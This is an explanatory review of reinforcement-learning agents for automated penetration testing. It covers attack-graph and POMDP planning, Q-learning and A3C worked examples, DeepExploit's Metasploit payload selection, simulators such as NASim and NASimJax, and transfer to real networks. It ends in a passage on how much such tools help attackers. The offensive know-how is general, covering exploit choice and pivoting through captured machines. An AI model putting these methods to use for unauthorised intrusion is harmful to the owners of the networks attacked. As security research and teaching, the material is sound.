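# Reinforcement learning for automated penetration testing and what it implies about AI-assisted cyberattacks

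## How is a penetration test turned into a reinforcement learning problem?

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Hiring specialists to run these tests is slow and expensive, and since the late 1990s researchers have tried to automate parts of the work. Since 2018 much of that effort has used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. DeepExploit, released in 2018, applied RL to real vulnerable machines, but most later agents have trained on simulated networks.

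### What the tester does, and what the tools already do

*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) divides a network test into five phases. The tester first finds out which machines exist and what services they run, then scans those services for known flaws. Next, the tester runs an exploit, which is code or input that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorized access. If the exploit gives only an ordinary user's rights, the tester looks for a second flaw that gives an administrator's. Finally, the tester writes a report with recommended fixes.

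In a network, the middle phases repeat because each captured machine opens a route to others. *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) sorts machines into controlled, reachable and unreachable. A successful exploit turns a reachable machine into a controlled one and makes its unreachable neighbours reachable. The probing before any exploit is often the slow part, according to *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Zennaro and Erdődi, 2020).

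Much of the technical work in penetration testing is already automated. Metasploit, an open-source framework dating from 2003, includes scanners and a large library of ready-made exploits for known flaws. The tester picks an exploit that fits the scan results and launches it. Metasploit then handles the details, including delivery of the payload, the code that runs on the target once an exploit has worked. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018) describes a division of labour in which the human no longer has to write exploits but still makes the tactical decision of which one to launch. On a network, that means choosing which exploits to use, against which machines, and in what order.

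RL agents for penetration testing take over that choice. They pick from a fixed list of known exploits and are not required to discover new flaws.

### Planning before learning

The first attempts to automate the choice used attack graphs, which *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) traces to work by Phillips and Swiler in 1998. In a typical attack graph, each node is a condition the system can be in, and each edge is an exploit that moves it from one condition to another. A path from the outside to a valuable machine is an attack, and standard search methods can find it. But whoever builds the graph must know the whole network and the software on every machine. Even the network's owner rarely knows what software is on every machine, because users install and update their own programs. Core Security, a company that has sold attack planning of this general kind since 2010, dealt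 with this by scanning widely first and then planning against the most plausible configuration. The scans take time and add network traffic, and they still leave some things unknown.

Attack graphs could also become too large. Cody (2022) notes in *A Layered Reference Model for Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning* that each added machine can double the size of the oldest kind of attack graph. Later methods cut the growth to roughly the square or cube of the number of machines by assuming that attackers never lose access they have gained.

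Other researchers allowed for uncertainty by modelling the test as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Given those probabilities, a planner can compute the best course of action without attacking anything. Hoffmann suggests taking the probabilities from a testing company's existing records of how often an exploit works on machines that look alike from outside. Schwartz objects that these probabilities vary widely between systems and become outdated as software changes.

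A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state and must gather information. *Automated planning for remote penetration testing* (2009) borrowed techniques from POMDPs, and Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann developed a full POMDP model in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2012). Their planner needs to be given the probability of every configuration each machine might have. They derived these probabilities from a simple model of how often people update their software, whose own probabilities they estimated themselves.

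With RL, the designer supplies only a description of the states, a list of actions and a reward, and the agent learns what the actions do by trying them. Schwartz argues that when a new exploit comes out, it is enough to add it to the list and let the agent learn how well it works.

Success probabilities are unnecessary only if the agent practises on real software. In a simulator, which computes the outcomes of scans and exploits without running real machines, someone has to specify them. Schwartz's simulator by default draws them from three values (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) according to how hard a public scoring system rates common attacks. Of the twelve RL studies that Cody tabulates, eight use the same scoring system to build their models. Cody relays the criticism that models built from such scores alone are heavily biased towards known vulnerabilities. Zennaro and Erdődi, who trained agents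 on simplified hacking contests, also found that some prior knowledge may be necessary in practice to make a problem solvable.

### States, actions and rewards

Schwartz's formulation has been influential, and Simon and colleagues still build on a later version of the simulator. The state is what the attacker knows. For each machine, the state records whether the attacker has compromised it, whether the attacker can reach it, and whether each service the attacker has an exploit for is present, absent or unknown. The state doesn't include firewall rules, so the agent has to infer them from failed exploits.

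With three possible values per service per machine, the number of states grows as

$$3^{|E| \times |M|}$$

where $|E|$ is the number of exploitable services and $|M|$ the number of machines. Two machines and three services give 729 combinations. Sixteen machines and five services give $3^{80}$, or about $10^{38}$, for a network that a small office might have.

The list of actions is short by comparison. Each machine has one exploit per service and one scan, so the same sixteen-machine network has 96 actions. A scan always reveals which services are running. An exploit can succeed only if the machine is reachable, the service is running and no firewall blocks it, and even then it succeeds only with some probability.

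The reward for a step is the value of any machine newly taken, minus the cost of the action:

$$R(s, a, s') = \text{value}(s', s) - \text{cost}(a)$$

In Schwartz's experiments, only a few sensitive machines, such as those holding confidential documents, carry a reward. The agent therefore gets the most reward by reaching them in as few steps as it can.

These numbers determine much of the agent's behaviour. An action that costs 1 and might win 10 breaks even at a 10% chance of success. Simon and colleagues set the cost of a scan at 1 and an exploit at 3, and they value an ordinary machine at 5 and a sensitive one at 100. With those values, a final exploit against a sensitive machine is worth trying at any chance of success above 3%, so the attacker is much more persistent. Cost can also represent different things. Sarraute and colleagues give each action one cost for the time it takes and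 another for the risk of detection. Schwartz's experiments give every action a cost of 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer a quiet exploit to a noisy one. Hoffmann doubts that users would know how to set such rewards, although the result depends crucially on them. He proposes giving the simulated attacker a fixed budget and maximising its chance of reaching the target.

### How the agent learns: Q-learning on two machines

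What the agent ends up with is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Q-learning, the method Schwartz used, gets there by keeping a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much total reward will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the new state. The term with the maximum is the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from $s'$. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience moves the estimate, and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. The formula does not include the transition probabilities.

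A simple example has two machines. The attacker can reach the second only through the first, and only the second holds anything of value. In Schwartz's settings, each action subtracts 1 from the reward, the prize is 10, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. All estimates start at zero, and for now every exploit works.

On the first run, the agent exploits machine one and receives −1, the penalty for acting. Its estimates don't yet include any later reward, so the estimate for that exploit drops to −0.1. The agent then exploits machine two, receives 10 − 1 = 9, and the run ends. The estimate for the second exploit rises from 0 to 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

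On the second run, taking over machine one leads to a state where the best known action is worth 0.9, which almost cancels the penalty of 1. By the fourth run, the first exploit has a positive value.

| Successful runs | Value of first exploit | Value of second exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 1.71 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 3.10 |
| Many | 7.91 | 9.00 |

The second value settles at 9, the reward of 10 minus the penalty of 1 for acting. The first settles at −1 + 0.99 × 9 = 7.91. The first exploit earns no reward by itself, but the agent learns to value it almost as much as the second because credit for the final reward passes back one step at a time. The agent learns longer chains the same way, but more slowly.

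The table also shows why the agent has to experiment. After one run, the correct first move has a value of −0.1, while untried actions still have a value of 0, so an agent that always chose the action with the highest value would abandon the right path immediately after finding it. Schwartz's agents with this problem start by choosing actions entirely at random and gradually reduce random choices to 5%. Q-learning provably converges on the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state enough times. With $10^{38}$ states, no agent can do that or even store the table, so for larger problems researchers replace the table with a neural network that estimates values for states the agent has never visited.

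If the second exploit instead has a one-in-five chance of working on each attempt, independent of earlier attempts, its long-run value falls from 9 to about 4.8. That is still well above zero, so the agent learns to repeat the exploit until it works.

### What a real attacker cannot see

Retrying a failed exploit on a real machine is usually pointless. Whether an exploit works depends mostly on the target's configuration: the version of the program, the patches installed, and the protections switched on. An exploit that fails once will normally fail every time. In the MDP, however, an exploit that the target is immune to will still "succeed" eventually, which Hoffmann calls a kind of dice throw. One fix is to allow each exploit only one attempt per machine. This stops the repetition, but the agent still learns nothing from a failure about its other exploits.

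The POMDP puts the uncertainty where the attacker actually has it, in the state. The attacker holds a belief $b$, a probability for each configuration the target might have, and updates it after taking action $a$ and observing $o$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)} \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

$T$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of seeing $o$ in $s'$. In practice this often means ruling out possibilities. In one example from the 2013 paper, the attacker starts with eight equally likely configurations. A scan that identifies the operating system leaves four, each with probability 1/4. A failed exploit also gives the attacker information, but it rules out only one of the eight.

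The 2012 paper shows how much this can change a decision. An attacker has two exploits for two different programs on the same machine, and a single memory protection defeats both. Success earns 100 and every action subtracts 10. After a scan shows that the first program is probably there, the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so it is worth launching, with an expected return of 20 − 10 = 10. If the attacker tries the first exploit and it fails, the most likely explanation is that the protection is on. The second exploit's chance then drops to about 5% and its expected return to 5 − 10 = −5, so the best policy is to give up on that machine. An attacker following an MDP with fixed success probabilities would still try the second exploit, because in that model the first exploit's failure doesn't change the second's chance of success.

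The attacker uses the same reasoning to decide when to skip a scan. In another of their examples, the planner checks whether a web server's port is open and then goes directly to the Windows exploit, because Windows is the most likely operating system and confirming it isn't worth another scan.

Exact solutions are practical only for small networks. Even with only three states per machine, the solver that Sarraute and colleagues used ran out of memory at eight machines. They instead solved a POMDP for one machine at a time and combined the answers, which handled about 100 machines and 100 exploits in under 37 seconds. On networks of up to six machines, where they could compare this approximation with the full model, it lost about 2% of the attack's value on average and 14% at worst.

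Most RL researchers still used the easier model, the fully observable MDP. Eleven of the twelve studies in Cody's table use it, and Simon and colleagues report that the practice continues. Schwartz's version is a partial exception, since its state marks unscanned services as unknown, but it gives the agent the full network layout from the start. The simplification does little visible harm on one fixed network, where the hidden configuration is the same in every run and the agent can memorize which exploit works where, but it causes problems when the network changes.

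Simon and colleagues therefore generated a new network of five to eight machines for every run and showed the agent only the result of its latest action. They compared several ways of giving the agent a memory, including recurrent and transformer neural networks. One of the simplest worked best, a running record of everything the agent had found so far, much like a human tester's notes. With this record, the agent reached a stable policy after about one million steps, compared with two million for the transformer and four million for the others.

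Notes only help if they are accurate and stay accurate. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) lists misleading tool output, targets that stop responding after an exploit, and unchecked wrong assumptions among the uncertainties that human testers face. In Simon and colleagues' simulator, scans never return misleading results, failed exploits never crash their targets, and nobody defends the network. Sarraute and colleagues concede that their own model also lacks a defender, and that once an administrator notices the attack and responds, the problem becomes a game against an opponent.

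## What did DeepExploit do, and how much did it learn?

Isao Takaesu, a web security engineer at Mitsui Bussan Secure Directions, wrote DeepExploit after working on two other tools that applied machine learning to websites. *SAIVS* (Takaesu and Terada, 2016) described a scanner that used Q-learning to learn what to type into login and sign-up forms. *GyoiThon* (2018), which did not use RL, identified the software behind a website and then launched matching Metasploit exploits.

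Takaesu showed DeepExploit in 2018 at Arsenal, the part of the Black Hat USA security conference where developers demonstrate their tools. Its README, the description that accompanies the code, was online by 1 June 2018, when a forum user, Fi8sVrs (2018), posted a copy. Schwartz's thesis came out that November, and Schwartz believed it was the first work to use RL for penetration testing.

### From port scan to report

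DeepExploit starts with a port scan, which lists a machine's open ports and, where possible, the operating system and the name and version of the program behind each port. Websites need more work because several products can run behind one port. According to Takaesu's later README, *Deep Exploit*, the tool looks for files that known products install by default and crawls the site for other clues, such as a response that names the program that sent it. To interpret subtler clues, such as the usual length and format of a product's cookies, Takaesu used naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier.

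For each category, Naive Bayes multiplies together the probabilities of seeing each clue, then picks the category with the highest result. In an example from Takaesu and Terada's 2016 paper, a web page contains the words "Sign in", "Email" and "Password". These words appear on 90%, 50% and 50% of login pages, so "login" scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. The same calculation gives 0.05 for a sign-up page and 0.001 for a search page, so the classifier picks "login". DeepExploit does the same with cookie formats and product names.

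Next, a neural network picks a payload and Metasploit launches the exploit. If the exploit succeeds, DeepExploit uses the captured machine as a relay to scan and attack the internal machines behind it. At the end, it writes a report on the weaknesses it found.

Kissner (2019), in *Hacking Neural Networks*, called DeepExploit probably the most interesting use of deep learning in offensive security up to then, but noted that it uses machine learning only for information gathering and the main exploitation step. The rest is conventional automation. The neural network outputs only a payload, so it doesn't seem to have learned which machine to attack next, which was a large part of the problem Schwartz's agents had to solve.

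The June 2018 README also describes a brute-force mode that used no learning. The user named the products on the target, and DeepExploit tried every combination of exploit, target setting and payload that Metasploit had for them. The README shows a version of Metasploit with 1,699 exploits and 503 payloads, so trying to exploit a single flaw could take hundreds of attempts. The learned mode was supposed to go straight to a combination that works.

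### Learning from 10,000 attacks

DeepExploit learned with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), an algorithm that, unlike Q-learning, trains the policy directly. One part of the neural network, the actor, gives each payload a probability based on what the scan found. Another part, the critic, estimates $V(s)$, the average reward the agent can expect in situation $s$.

After an attempt, A3C compares the reward with the critic's estimate. If the attempt ends the round, the difference, known as the advantage, is

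$$A = r - V(s)$$

and the actor's weights $\theta$ change by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the actor gave to payload $a$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient is the direction that makes the payload more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. For longer tasks, A3C replaces $r$ with the next few rewards plus the critic's estimate of what comes after them.

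Suppose a working payload gives a reward of 100, a failure gives −1, and the agent currently picks a working payload one time in ten. An accurate critic would estimate an average reward of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1. A success then has an advantage of about 91 and makes the agent much more likely to choose that payload again, while a failure has an advantage of about −10. When the agent picks a working payload nine times in ten, the estimate rises to about 90. Another success then changes little, but a failure has an advantage of about −91 and makes the agent much less likely to choose the payload that failed.

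"Asynchronous" means that parallel workers train without waiting for one another. Each worker has its own copy of the neural network and attacks a training machine by itself, then sends its updates to a central copy and collects the latest version. Takaesu's demonstration ran ten workers at once. Parallel workers are useful because a real exploit takes much longer to run than a simulated one, and each worker has to wait for the result. Takaesu's test machine had only a laptop processor, 8 GB of memory and no graphics card.

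DeepExploit trained by making more than 10,000 exploit attempts on machines such as Metasploitable 2, Metasploitable 3 and OWASP BWA (Broken Web Applications), which are built with known flaws for people to practise on. Its neural network received the target's operating system, product name, version and similar details, and returned a payload. The reward depended on whether the exploit worked, so nobody had to prepare labelled examples.

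### A neural network or a look-up table?

Takaesu's main claim for the trained tool is that it can succeed in a "minimum 1 attempt", which is a best case. Takaesu gives no average and no success rate on machines outside the training set. The June README separates training servers from a testing server but doesn't identify the testing server, which could have been another copy of a training machine.

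The problem is also much simpler than the long chains of decisions that RL can handle. A payload either works against a given program or it doesn't, and the choice of payload has little effect on what the agent should do about the next program. A table could store the answers, with each row listing a product, its version and the payload that worked. Kissner writes more generally that a neural network with too much capacity and too much training almost acts like a look-up table.

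A table could probably have replaced DeepExploit's neural network on Metasploitable 2. Chen, Hu and colleagues ran DeepExploit on that machine for *GAIL-PT* (2022) and found that Metasploit could exploit only 11 types of service there. They count 593 payloads in Metasploit. With one exploit per service, that makes 11 × 593 = 6,523 combinations, fewer than the attempts Takaesu used for training. Some services have several exploits, so the true number is higher, but a table could still hold it. This is an inference from the design, since neither Takaesu nor Chen and colleagues tested a table.

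*Automated Vulnerability Exploitation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes closest to such a comparison, on nearly the same task. The agent knows the operating system and the flaw, and has to pick a Metasploit payload that opens a connection back to the attacker. The researchers trained one agent with a table of Q-values and another with a neural network. With one flaw and 194 payloads, the table's best success rate was 88.4% and the neural network's was 96.6%. With four flaws and 256 payloads, the gap was smaller, at 71.2% against 73.6%. The researchers attribute the neural network's lead to its continued learning after deployment, while the table stayed fixed. But a program can keep updating a table too, so the lead may be due more to how they ran the two agents than to the limits of a table.

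A neural network could still be useful if it could predict which exploits would work on products it wasn't trained on. Chen and colleagues describe the network's input as five numbers, which stand for the operating system, service, version, protocol and exploit. This makes such predictions hard, because unrelated programs can have neighbouring numbers, and a single patch can make an exploit that works on one version fail on the next.

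Even a table-based agent can easily transfer some of what it learns to a new system. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers trained the agent against a flawed database program on Windows 10, and it then exploited the same program on Windows 11 in about eight seconds. Because the flaw was also the same, the agent only had to reuse a payload that had already worked. The researchers left for future work any flaws that the agent had not trained on.

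### Outside tests

Chen and colleagues used DeepExploit as the baseline for their own method. Their agents attacked Metasploitable 2 for 200,000 rounds with 20 parallel workers, and received a reward of 100 for full control of the machine, 1 for more limited access and −1 for a failure. DeepExploit couldn't complete this training in its original form. Late in the run its loss, the error that training is supposed to reduce, exploded, and the neural network never settled on a policy. Chen and colleagues had to change the loss function to get a usable baseline. Takaesu may never have seen the problem if the original training runs were much shorter.

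Their own method uses generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which gives the agent successful examples to copy. They saved about 57,000 choices that had led to full control and trained an extra neural network to tell these apart from the agent's current choices. The agent earned more reward when its choices more closely resembled the saved ones. They also tried a different learning algorithm, DPPO (distributed proximal policy optimization), which limits how much the policy can change in one update.

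| Agent | Time to exploit all 11 service types, compared with modified DeepExploit |
|---|---|
| DPPO | −17.1% |
| A3C with GAIL | −46.1% |
| DPPO with GAIL | −55.7% |

Over the 200,000 rounds, A3C with GAIL also took full control 75.7% more often than the modified DeepExploit, and DPPO with GAIL 46.5% more often. So DeepExploit was far from the best learner available, even on a machine that Takaesu had used for training. But Chen and colleagues trained and scored every agent on that one machine, Metasploitable 2, so an agent that had memorized it would have done very well. They measured how quickly an agent learns one target and did not test whether it can attack another.

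The absolute success rate may also have been very low. The two GAIL agents differed by 260 takeovers. Combined with the percentages, that difference implies about 890 takeovers for the modified DeepExploit, or fewer than one in every 200 rounds. That total includes the random choices agents make while exploring. The estimate is only a rough guide because it is hard to reconcile with the 57,000 successful examples that Chen and colleagues say they collected.

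Patel and Almaiah (2026) write in *PentestChain* that DeepExploit did not generalise beyond its training targets. This may well be right, but the claim is one sentence in their review of earlier work, and they report no test of DeepExploit to support it.

Their own tool is more informative because it resembles the look-up table that DeepExploit may have amounted to. They wrote a list of 41 entries by hand. Each entry matches a port and a piece of text from the scan, often an exact version number, to an exploit and a payload. A language model makes a suggestion only when nothing on the list matches. On Metasploitable 2, the tool had 11 or 12 exploits ready in each run, with no training.

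It is less clear how many of those exploits worked. Patel and Almaiah count 12 as confirmed but describe only two sessions on the machine in detail. "Confirmed" seems to sometimes mean only that an entry matched. They count three confirmed exploits for OWASP BWA, which runs on Linux, but the three matches they list include a Windows exploit.

They also tried the tool once on a modern Debian Linux machine with three services, most of them patched. No entry on the list matched, and the tool never got in. DeepExploit might have done no better, because it can only choose among the exploits in Metasploit, and better learning won't help if none of them works on a patched program.

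DeepExploit's code is still public but old. Takaesu tested it with 2018 versions of Metasploit and the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Its repository, *Machine Learning and Security* (13o-bbr-bbq, 2017), was last changed on 2 September 2022, according to an index that checked it in April 2025. The repository also holds several of Takaesu's other projects, so the last change to DeepExploit itself may have been earlier.

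## How well do agents trained on simulated networks work, and does it carry over to real ones?

Researchers train in simulators mainly because they are fast. Schwartz ran NASim (Network Attack Simulator), the simulator from the 2018 thesis, on a laptop and measured between 17,000 and 126,000 actions a second, depending mostly on the size of the network. Between two virtual machines, scanning one port took a quarter of a second and an exploit took 3 to 5 seconds. DeepExploit trained on real machines with more than 10,000 exploit attempts. At Schwartz's speeds, 10,000 exploits run one after another would take 8 to 14 hours on virtual machines and less than a second in NASim. Real software also has to be restored after every attack. Caldwell's 2021 conference talk, *Training an Autonomous Pentester with Deep RL*, gives this as a reason for training in simulation, because resetting virtual machines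 before every practice run would be too slow.

NASim runs fast because it leaves out details of real networks. It simulates an exploit by checking a few conditions and then deciding at random whether the exploit succeeds, so an agent can learn only what the designer included in the simulation.

### Sixteen machines in two minutes

Schwartz tested agents on three simulated networks, each with 16 machines, five exploitable services and two sensitive machines. One had a standard company layout, one was a single site, and one was spread over several sites. Each agent knew the layout from the start and trained for two minutes on the same network it was tested on. Deep Q-learning, the neural-network version of Q-learning, took over both sensitive machines in all 30 test runs on every network.

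An agent that chose its actions at random also did fairly well. Within the limit of 500 actions, it solved 97% of runs on the single site, 40% on the standard network and 53% on the multi-site network. A high success rate on the single site is therefore little evidence of skill. The agents differed more in efficiency. The rewards imply that the deep Q-learning agent needed three or four actions in its best runs, while the random agent needed 69 on the single site, 118 on the standard network and 197 on the multi-site network.

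Schwartz then generated networks of 3 to 43 machines and trained new agents on each for two minutes, regardless of size. All the agents beat random play on networks of up to 18 machines. Beyond that, deep Q-learning's performance declined quickly, although it still solved more than half of the runs at 28 machines. One of the table-based agents maintained its performance until 33 machines but did worse than random play at 43. Because larger networks got no extra training time, these declines may partly reflect too little practice. Schwartz expected deep Q-learning to cope with larger networks with more training time.

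Deep Q-learning also struggled when Schwartz raised the number of exploitable services from 1 to 51 on networks of 18 machines, doing about as well as random play throughout. Schwartz's explanation is that extra actions make the neural network larger and slower, so it gets less practice in the same two minutes even though it has more situations to learn about.

### Networks the agent has not seen

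An agent trained and tested on the same network can succeed by memorizing it. Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, checked for this by shuffling the addresses of four machines, which gives 24 orderings of an otherwise identical network. Deep Q-learning could solve one ordering, but when they trained it on two, none of the 384 versions they tried could solve either. Agents trained on a single ordering also learned to skip scanning, since scanning reduces the reward and is useless to an agent that has memorized the network.

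A3C, the algorithm behind DeepExploit, did better. In a scenario about software flaws, it solved all 24 orderings after training on 20 of them. In a scenario about intercepted passwords, it solved all 24 after training on 12, but those 12 probably included most of the different networks. Two of the four machines were empty and interchangeable, so the 24 orderings contained only 12 different networks.

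Part of the problem is how researchers usually build the agent's neural network. It takes in the machines as one long list and has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about a machine listed third doesn't apply when the same machine is listed seventh. *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) compared this design with one that processes every machine with the same weights. The two did about equally well on the kinds of network they had trained on, but the second did better on networks with a different layout and size, where the standard design did poorly. The second design was also smaller, with about 4,700 parameters compared with 77,000.

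Another remedy is to vary the training networks. Simon and colleagues trained one agent on four fixed networks and another on a newly generated network for every run. The agent trained on fixed networks earned an average reward of 195 on those four but failed badly on 100 new ones. The other earned 167 on both its training networks and the new ones.

Even the varied networks had patterns that agents could learn. Most of the agents that Simon and colleagues trained did best on networks of seven machines, because the generator always put the seventh machine in a predictable place. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026), a paper about training defensive agents, warns that agents that learn from a simulator's artifacts may do very well in the simulator but behave unpredictably in the real world.

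### Forty machines and a billion steps

A simulator that runs on graphics processors made longer training practical. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) reached about 4 million steps a second during training, up to 80 times as fast as NASim. Its networks are also harder than Schwartz's, because each run uses a newly generated network and the agent has to discover the layout as well as the software on each machine.

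The agent also has more to choose from. For each machine there are four kinds of scan. There is also one exploit for every pairing of two operating systems with three vulnerable services, and one way to gain administrator rights for every pairing with three vulnerable background processes. For $N$ machines, the number of actions is

$$|A| = N \times \left(4 + 2 \times (3 + 3)\right) = 16N$$

so 16 machines give 256 actions and 40 machines give 640. Schwartz's 16-machine networks had 96.

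The researchers trained two standard algorithms on 40 machines for a billion steps each. A billion scans at the speed Schwartz measured on virtual machines would take about eight years. The researchers then tested the agents on 50 networks from the same generator. PQN, a version of Q-learning that learns from many simulations in parallel, solved about 37%. PPO (proximal policy optimization), whose distributed version Chen and colleagues used against Metasploitable 2, solved about 15%. Simon and colleagues write that neither result amounts to a meaningful policy.

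Changing which networks the agent trained on made a large difference. The usual method, domain randomization, draws a new random network for every run. PPO trained this way on densely connected networks of 26 machines solved only about 29% of test networks, and 19% when the agent was given a memory. Another method, prioritized level replay, stores the networks on which the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve and trains it on them again. With this method and a memory, the agent solved more than 90%. On 40 machines, again with dense training networks, it solved about 72%. These scores are averages over networks with different densities of connections, so they aren't directly comparable with the 37% and 15%.

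Training on sparse networks worked best for networks of both 26 and 40 machines, even when the test networks were dense. In a sparse network, the agent can't reach many of the machines, so it practises short attacks before it has to learn long ones. The failure on 40 machines was therefore partly due to how the agent was trained, which better training can fix.

However, NASimJax greatly simplifies the attack. It defines each exploit only by the operating system and the service or process it works against, not by a specific vulnerability. It also leaves out defenders, detection, the timing of exploits, keeping access to a captured machine, and data theft. The test networks differed from the training networks only in how densely they were connected. Simon and colleagues did not test the agents on real networks or virtual machines.

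### From one simulator to another

A policy may fail to carry over even between two simulators, because each describes the network differently. In CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021, the attacker connects to a machine or launches a local or remote exploit, and must specify both the machine it acts from and the one it acts on, according to *The MAL Simulator* (2026). Actions in NASim specify only the target, so an agent trained there can't produce a valid CyberBattleSim action without some translation.

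Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, tested such translations by training a policy in a simulator called CyberWheel and measuring its zero-shot transfer, or how well it worked in a new environment without further training. Their hand-written translation describes each machine by the stage the attack on it has reached, such as discovery or exploitation. The policy picks the machine on which to advance the attack, and fixed code turns that choice into an action the new simulator accepts.

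They also added a learned alignment, in which one neural network re-encodes the observations and a second is trained to predict which simulator they came from. The first network trains until the second's predictions are no better than chance. The table gives the results for an agent with 25 steps to win in NetSecGame, a simulator fairly similar to CyberWheel.

| Method | Wins in CyberWheel (training) | Wins in NetSecGame |
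|---|---|---|
| Random play | – | 0.2% |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Hand-written translation | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Hand-written translation and learned alignment | 60.5% | 45.2% |

A policy that almost always won in the CyberWheel simulator lost more than half the time in another simulator, NetSecGame. Learned alignment narrowed the gap in win rates from about 52 percentage points to 15, but only because the policy got worse in CyberWheel, without improving in NetSecGame.

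Alignment helped much more in CyberBattleSim, which differs more from CyberWheel. With the hand-written translation alone, the policy did almost nothing and captured no machines, which was worse than random play. With learned alignment, it won all 20 test runs. The task was a simple one on a chain of machines, and the fixed code helped by choosing the specific action. The random agent apparently had no such help, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the success was due to the policy.

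Saika and colleagues also compared the policies with a reference policy in an emulator, which runs real software on virtual machines or containers so that the agent's actions have real effects. They measured how closely the policies' mix of action types matched the reference policy's, with 0 meaning identical. The translated policies scored 0.085 and 0.087, and the untranslated CyberWheel policy scored 0.111. These scores don't measure success, because an agent could use the right proportions of scans and exploits and still aim them at the wrong machines. They left full emulation tests for future work and expect difficulties with mismatched software versions, delayed feedback and services that behave inconsistently.

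### On running machines

Some earlier projects tried to connect their agents to real software. In *Automated Penetration Testing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hu, Beuran and Tan described AutoPentest-DRL, which uses deep Q-learning to pick the best attack path through a network. They modelled a small company with three machines and used data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to fill in the services and flaws. After training on 2,000 variations, the agent found the best path in 86% of 1,000 others. But a conventional search had already listed every path to the target before the agent began. The link to Metasploit was unfinished, so the agent never attacked a real machine.

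Caldwell had a simulation-trained agent operate Metasploit against a real vulnerable machine. The talk's abstract gives no success rate.

Janisch and colleagues used NASimEmu, which combines a modified NASim with an emulator that turns an agent's actions into Metasploit commands. They trained an agent in simulation on two kinds of small network, then placed it in an emulated network of ten virtual machines, including the router and the attacker's own machine. The agent captured one machine, used it to reach parts of the network behind a firewall, and recovered a file from a sensitive machine. This took 17 steps, not counting a few pointless scans.

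The test is good evidence that a policy can move from a simulator to real software, but it was a single run on a kind of network the agent had trained on. Every sensitive machine in these scenarios also ran the same database program, which gave the agent a convenient clue.

Unlike the simulation, the emulated network sometimes had unreliable connections, and exploits sometimes failed for no obvious reason. The agent recovered by trying again, without working out what was wrong. It had no memory, and a failed action didn't change what it saw, so it usually repeated the action. Retrying worked because the researchers had installed software vulnerable to the exploits. On a patched machine, the same agent would probably have kept repeating an exploit that could never succeed.

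Training on running machines avoids some of the simulator's mistakes. *PenGym* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains agents on a cyber range, a purpose-built network of running machines. Its agents took 7.72 steps on average to reach the goal, about 35% fewer than the 11.95 taken by agents trained in simulation, though these averages don't show how often either kind of agent failed. *CyGIL* (2021) also trains agents on emulated networks. *Mind the Gap* (2024) proposes a compromise in which the agent first learns in the real environment, gathering enough information to build a simulation of it, and then trains on many altered versions of that simulation.

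### Defenders and missing exploits

More computing power helps with large networks, varied training helps with unfamiliar ones, and translation helps when observations and actions don't match. None of these gives the agent experience against a defender. Janisch and colleagues' emulator runs real software, but nobody is watching the network. Their framework can include a decoy machine that reduces the agent's reward, but not a defender who responds. According to *The MAL Simulator*, the original CyberBattleSim doesn't let a defending agent act either.

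Without a defender, a noisy attack can look almost as good as a careful one. In 2025 experiments by Simon and colleagues, an agent that used a transformer neural network learned to skip scanning and try one exploit after another. It finished in 15 to 20 steps, about as quickly as the agent that kept a record of its findings, though it earned less reward. Guessing was quick because the agent had only four exploits to try on each machine, whereas Metasploit had about 1,700 in 2018. On a monitored network, every failed attempt also gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

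The agents also depend on a fixed list of exploits. Schwartz's neural network has one output for each scan and exploit on each machine, so adding an exploit requires new outputs and more training. The fixed list is less of a limitation in simulation than it would be in practice, because the generators in NASim and NASimJax ensure that the available exploits are enough to reach the sensitive machines. An agent that solves 37% of networks in NASimJax fails on the rest even though a successful attack always exists.

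On a real network, there may be no attack that would succeed, and the agent would have to decide when to give up. Janisch and colleagues included a network with no sensitive machines, where the best choice is to stop as soon as the agent recognizes that there are none. Their agents couldn't do this, so the researchers ended every run after 20 steps.

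## What do these agents imply about how much AI helps attackers?

An agent can be good at attacking networks without being much help to attackers. What matters is uplift, the ability an attacker gains from a tool beyond what they would have without it. For a given attacker and target, it is the difference between two probabilities:

$$U = P(\text{success with the tool}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

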